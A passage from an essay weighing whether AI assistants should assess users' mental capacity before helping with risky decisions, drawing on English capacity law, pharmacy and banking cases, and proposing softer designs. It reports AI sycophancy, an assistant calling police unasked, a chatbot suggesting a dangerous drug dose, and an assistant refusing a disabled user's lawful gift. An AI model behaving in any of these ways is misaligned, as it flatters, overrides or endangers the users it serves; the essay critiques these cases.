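OpenAI also accepts that catching enough of these rare conversations will mean some false alarms. How much a false alarm matters depends on how the system responds. Showing a helpline number unnecessarily wastes a few seconds of the user's time, but if the system blocks a legitimate payment, he could lose the house he is buying.

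OpenAI uses a separate model to predict whether an account belongs to someone under 18. If the prediction is uncertain, OpenAI gives the user the under-18 version of ChatGPT, and an adult can then verify their age. This reverses the Act's presumption of capacity, because the user has the burden of proof. That is defensible for age because most adults can easily prove how old they are, but they have no similar document to show that they can weigh the risks of a loan.

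In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025) had clinicians grade 30 questions about suicide on five levels of risk, then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude always gave direct answers to questions at the lowest level of risk and never to those at the highest. At the levels in between, the chatbots' answers did not meaningfully follow the clinicians' grading. Gemini was much less likely than the other two to answer directly.

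The models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may grade the middle levels better. But the researchers graded questions, not the people asking them. A nurse writing an essay and a man in despair could type the same words, and a model with only those words to go on has to give both the same answer. A longer conversation would give the model more information, so an assessment might help there.

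### The case for assessing

The main argument for assessing capacity is that the right to make an unwise decision belongs to people who are able to decide. Suppose Mr Dunn is convinced the bank would refund him if Colin did not repay the £20,000. An assistant that sends the money has followed his instruction, but it has not respected a decision to risk a third of his savings, because he does not know he is risking them.

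Since TDB's case, social workers have had to follow up warning signs like this. The ruling rests on councils' duties, which software companies don't share, but there seems to be little reason for a company to ignore such a sign.

Models also tend to agree with their users. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did. A chatbot might therefore praise Mr Dunn's generosity instead of questioning him about the loan, as his solicitor did. Constantin reports that the new Spec tells models not to say what they think users want to hear. A compulsory assessment would go further by requiring the model to ask awkward questions, but the model's tendency to agree could spoil the assessment by leading it to accept vague answers.

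Finally, nobody else may be there to notice a problem. C had a surgeon and a solicitor, and Cyril's daughter saw how much he had paid for fish, but a man typing to a chatbot may have told no one. People have always made some bad decisions alone, but they often needed somebody else, such as a cashier or a travel agent, to carry them out. With an AI agent that can book, buy and pay, they may not have to speak to anyone.

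### The case against

Most adults who ask for help with a risky plan can decide for themselves. They include climbers, people who fast for religious reasons and people who lend money to friends. An assistant that assessed all of them would doubt each person's capacity until they had shown that they could reason, which the presumption of capacity exists to prevent.

An AI also has little evidence about a user's capacity. Software that looks for impairment in ordinary chat would mostly flag people who are not impaired. A conversation about the decision would be more informative, but the assistant may not know who else is in the room, and it can rarely ask the user's spouse whether the user has always been like this.

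A company is free to form an opinion about a user's capacity, as anyone is, but that opinion gives it no power to decide for the user, who also has no good way to contest it. KK was able to put her case to a judge, but a user whom an assistant misjudges may never learn that it assessed her, let alone why she failed. Her only remedy is to start a new chat or switch to another company, which someone who really cannot decide can do just as easily.

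Assessment also produces sensitive data. A note that a user probably cannot manage money would be valuable to lenders, insurers and, above all, fraudsters. Health companies have misused less revealing records. In 2023 GoodRx, an American prescription discount service, paid $1.5 million after sharing its customers' prescription data with Facebook and Google despite promising them privacy. A company could delete each assessment immediately, but then it could not notice a decline over several months or explain its decision to a user who complained.

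An assistant that assessed capacity would question some users far more than others. Suppose a woman mentions that she has schizophrenia while asking for help to sell her car. If this prompts an assessment that other sellers don't get, the assistant has made the kind of assumption that section 2(3) forbids. She probably won't mention her illness again, even when it is relevant.

Users can also learn the right answers, as Tony did with the rules about illegal images. They could share scripts online or get another chatbot to write their replies, and Colin could simply tell Mr Dunn what to type. OpenAI seems wary of this kind of questioning when a request might be illegal. In its 2025 Spec, it told models never to ask about a user's intentions in order to decide whether to refuse such requests.

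Better models will weaken some of these objections. A future assistant might interview people more skilfully than most professionals do, and vary its questions enough that users could not rely on scripted answers. The objections about privacy, unequal treatment and appeal would remain, because they do not depend on the quality of the interview.

### Does an AI need to ask?

An AI can refuse to help without first assessing someone's capacity, although both sides have so far assumed otherwise. Nobody has a general right to another's assistance, and an assistant that declines to send £20,000 leaves Mr Dunn legally free to send it himself. It can tell him that the payment looks too dangerous to handle and make no comment on his mental capacity.

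This answer is good enough when the company refuses because of the request. If no user can get instructions for a dangerous crash diet, the user's capacity is irrelevant. The answer is less convincing when the company refuses because of the person, as in the Iceland example. Culver and Gert complained about doctors who called a patient incompetent when they really meant to overrule him. A company could make the opposite mistake by acting on a view of someone's capacity without using the word, and so avoid the duty to presume capacity, offer support and give reasons. A company that refuses because of the person should at least tell the user what caused the concern, so that they can reply.

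The answer also assumes that the user has another way to act. Helen Ward, a fictional woman of 44 with motor neurone disease, can move only her eyes. She does her banking, shopping and correspondence through an AI assistant that follows her gaze. She wants to give her brother £20,000 to open a café. She knows that most of the money may be lost, and no one doubts her capacity. Her assistant declines because the gift is financially unwise.

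Anyone else could make the payment in a banking app in two minutes. Helen has to find somebody to do it for her, explain her private business and hope they don't object too. In law, the assistant has only withheld its help, but the effect on her is much the same as if someone had taken control of her money. The patient whose carers would serve only certain foods was in a similar position, but his carers at least feared that he would choke. A software company would find it much harder to explain why it should not have to pass on a gift to a brother.

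When a user acts mainly through an assistant, a refusal needs more justification. Helen's assistant should pass on any lawful instruction unless there is a specific reason to doubt that she can decide, or that the instruction is hers. If it refuses, the company should provide another way to make the payment, much as Butler-Sloss expected doctors who could not carry out Ms B's wish to find others who would.

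Helen's position may become more common. A few companies supply the models behind many products, so one company's cautious rule could apply to the same user on her phone and at her bank. People who let an agent run their accounts for years may also forget how to manage without it.

### Pharmacists, banks and brokers

Other businesses handle dangerous instructions every day without a full capacity assessment. American courts have set out pharmacists' duties in some detail. In *Happel v Wal-Mart* (2002), the pharmacy's computer listed a woman's allergy and produced an alert when she brought in a prescription for a related drug. The pharmacist overrode the alert without telling her or her doctor, and she had an allergic reaction. The Supreme Court of Illinois held that the pharmacy had a narrow duty to warn because it already had the information. In *Hooks SuperX v McLaughlin* (1994), the Supreme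 Court of Indiana held that a pharmacist should stop refilling a prescription for a dangerous drug when the customer comes back unreasonably early.

One of the pharmacist's duties arises from a fact on file and the other from a pattern of requests. Neither requires the pharmacist to interview customers about their reasoning. An AI service that remembers past conversations may have both kinds of information. In *Cottam v CVS Pharmacy*, a Massachusetts case from the same period, the court held that a pharmacy that takes on the task of warning customers must do so fully and accurately.

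In May 2025, a 19-year-old student in California told ChatGPT what he had taken and asked about adding a second drug. ChatGPT warned him that the combination was dangerous, but then suggested a dose. He died within hours, and his parents sued OpenAI a year later. ChatGPT should have stopped at the warning and told him how to get urgent help, which didn't require assessing his capacity.

Pharmacists have advantages that chatbots lack. A doctor has usually seen the patient first, and reference books list which drugs interact. A chatbot asked to help a user lend money to a friend has no comparable reference for checking whether that friend is safe to lend to.

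An English bank must promptly carry out a clear instruction from the customer herself, and it is not the bank's concern whether the payment is wise. The Supreme Court held this in *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), after fraudsters persuaded a woman to send £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates and she argued that Barclays should have stopped the payments. Nobody questioned Mrs Philipp's capacity, so the case is about a customer who was deceived, not one who was unable to decide.

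The rules now protect customers more, without requiring banks to assess their mental capacity. Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone is defrauding the customer. They must also generally refund victims of this type of fraud within the UK, up to £85,000. The refund does not cover a genuine loan that isn't repaid, so Mr Dunn could easily misunderstand the rule.

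American brokers can wait much longer. Rule 2165 of FINRA, the body that oversees them, lets a firm pause a payment or trade if it reasonably believes that someone is financially exploiting the customer. The rule covers customers aged 65 or over, and younger adults who the firm reasonably believes cannot protect their own interests because of an impairment. The first pause lasts up to 15 business days. The firm can add 10 more if its review supports the suspicion, and another 30 if it has reported the matter to the authorities, for a total of about 11 weeks. Within two business days of starting the pause, the firm must tell the people authorised to use the account and any trusted contact the customer has named, unless it suspects them of the exploitation.

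The American rule would cover Mr Dunn, who is 76, solely because he is 65 or over, which makes it a status test. The test is milder than most because the broker also needs evidence about Colin, and the money stays in Mr Dunn's account. But a long pause is still a serious interference for an older customer who has fallen in love or wants to help a friend.

These businesses mostly look at things that are easier to check than a customer's reasoning, such as a drug, a pattern or another person's conduct. They can also refer a problem to a doctor, an investigator or a regulator. An AI company that copied the pause without employing anyone to review it would leave the customer stuck.

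### Designs that stop short of an assessment

An AI company could borrow from these practices without deciding whether anyone has capacity. The table applies four possible designs to Mr Dunn's loan. In the middle column the AI can only advise him, and in the last it can also send the money.

| Design | The AI only advises | The AI can send £20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the relevant information and check that he understood it | It sets out the main risks and asks what he and Jean would do if Colin stopped paying. It corrects any mistake and goes on helping. | It asks the same question before paying. If he still expects a refund after several explanations, it does not send the money itself. |
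| Respond only to specific signs of doubt | It treats the loan as an ordinary request unless he says, for example, that Colin told him to keep it secret. | It pauses if such a sign appears, and tells him which remark caused the pause. |
| Delay irreversible acts | It suggests sleeping on it and drafts a loan agreement in the meantime. | It holds any large first payment to a new person for two days, and he can cancel it during that time. |
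| Offer a human | It suggests that he talk to his solicitor, or to Jean. | It connects him to a trained member of staff who can release the payment. |

When the AI only advises, none of these steps should be a condition of getting help. Mr Dunn still has to go to his bank, so a mistake by the AI is unlikely to be final. If the AI refused to discuss the loan, he would probably make it anyway, without hearing about the risks. The reasons for caution are much stronger when the AI can send the money itself, since Colin may spend it the same afternoon.

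Explaining and checking is the closest of the four to the Act's duty of support. It does some good even if Mr Dunn has capacity, because he may decide to lend less. The question should make him use the facts, such as how he would pay for a new boiler if Colin defaulted. Answering that requires some thought and is hard for Colin to rehearse with him. But hardly anyone would put up with such questions before every payment, so the company would have to keep them for large or unusual ones.

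An AI that questions a user's capacity only when it sees signs of a problem will leave most users alone. The signs should be things the user has said or done about the decision at hand, such as repeating a factual mistake after being corrected or suddenly departing from their usual spending. The weakness of this approach is that a clever fraudster avoids producing any signs. A user deceived by someone charming and patient may sound perfectly sensible.

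A company can impose a delay without judging the user's capacity, and can apply it to a banker of 40 as well as a pensioner of 76. A delay suits impulsive decisions best, because the traveller who wanted to fly to Iceland may feel differently after a night's sleep. It does much less against a fixed false belief, because Colin could wait two days and still hold his. It also disadvantages everyone else, including the buyer who loses a van to another customer who could pay at once.

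Users could protect themselves by setting their own limits in advance. On a Friday morning, Neil Marsh could tell an assistant to pay his rent first and hold any other large payment until Monday. In the pub that evening, he may well tell it to cancel the hold. If the cancellation takes a day to come into effect, he still controls his money but has time to change his mind.

A human reviewer is expensive, but it is the only one of the four designs to give the user something like an appeal. The reviewer can also ring Mr Dunn and hear whether someone is prompting him. The company should not contact his daughter without his agreement. The 2025 Spec treated even a much more sympathetic intervention as overstepping. In its example, a user feared someone hanging around outside their home, and the assistant said it was calling the police instead of telling the user to call. A trusted contact of the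 American kind avoids this problem if Mr Dunn chooses the person beforehand, although he might choose Colin.

The designs work better together. For a first payment of £20,000 to someone new, a reasonable system would explain the main risks, hold the money for a short time and involve staff only if a specific sign of doubt appeared. Helen's assistant could follow the same steps, as long as staff could complete her payment as well as stop it.

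There is little evidence on how well such a system would work. A company could test one by giving different versions to similar users and recording how many payments they cancelled, how many they later regretted, and how many sound payments the system delayed. It would also need to count the users who went elsewhere, since a system can appear safe merely because its riskiest users have left.

If Mr Dunn keeps insisting that the bank will refund him, the AI should leave the payment to a member of staff, who can find out why he believes it. The AI should send the payment if he understands that he may never get the money back, waits the two days and still wants Colin to have his van, and nothing suggests that Colin is deceiving or pressuring him.
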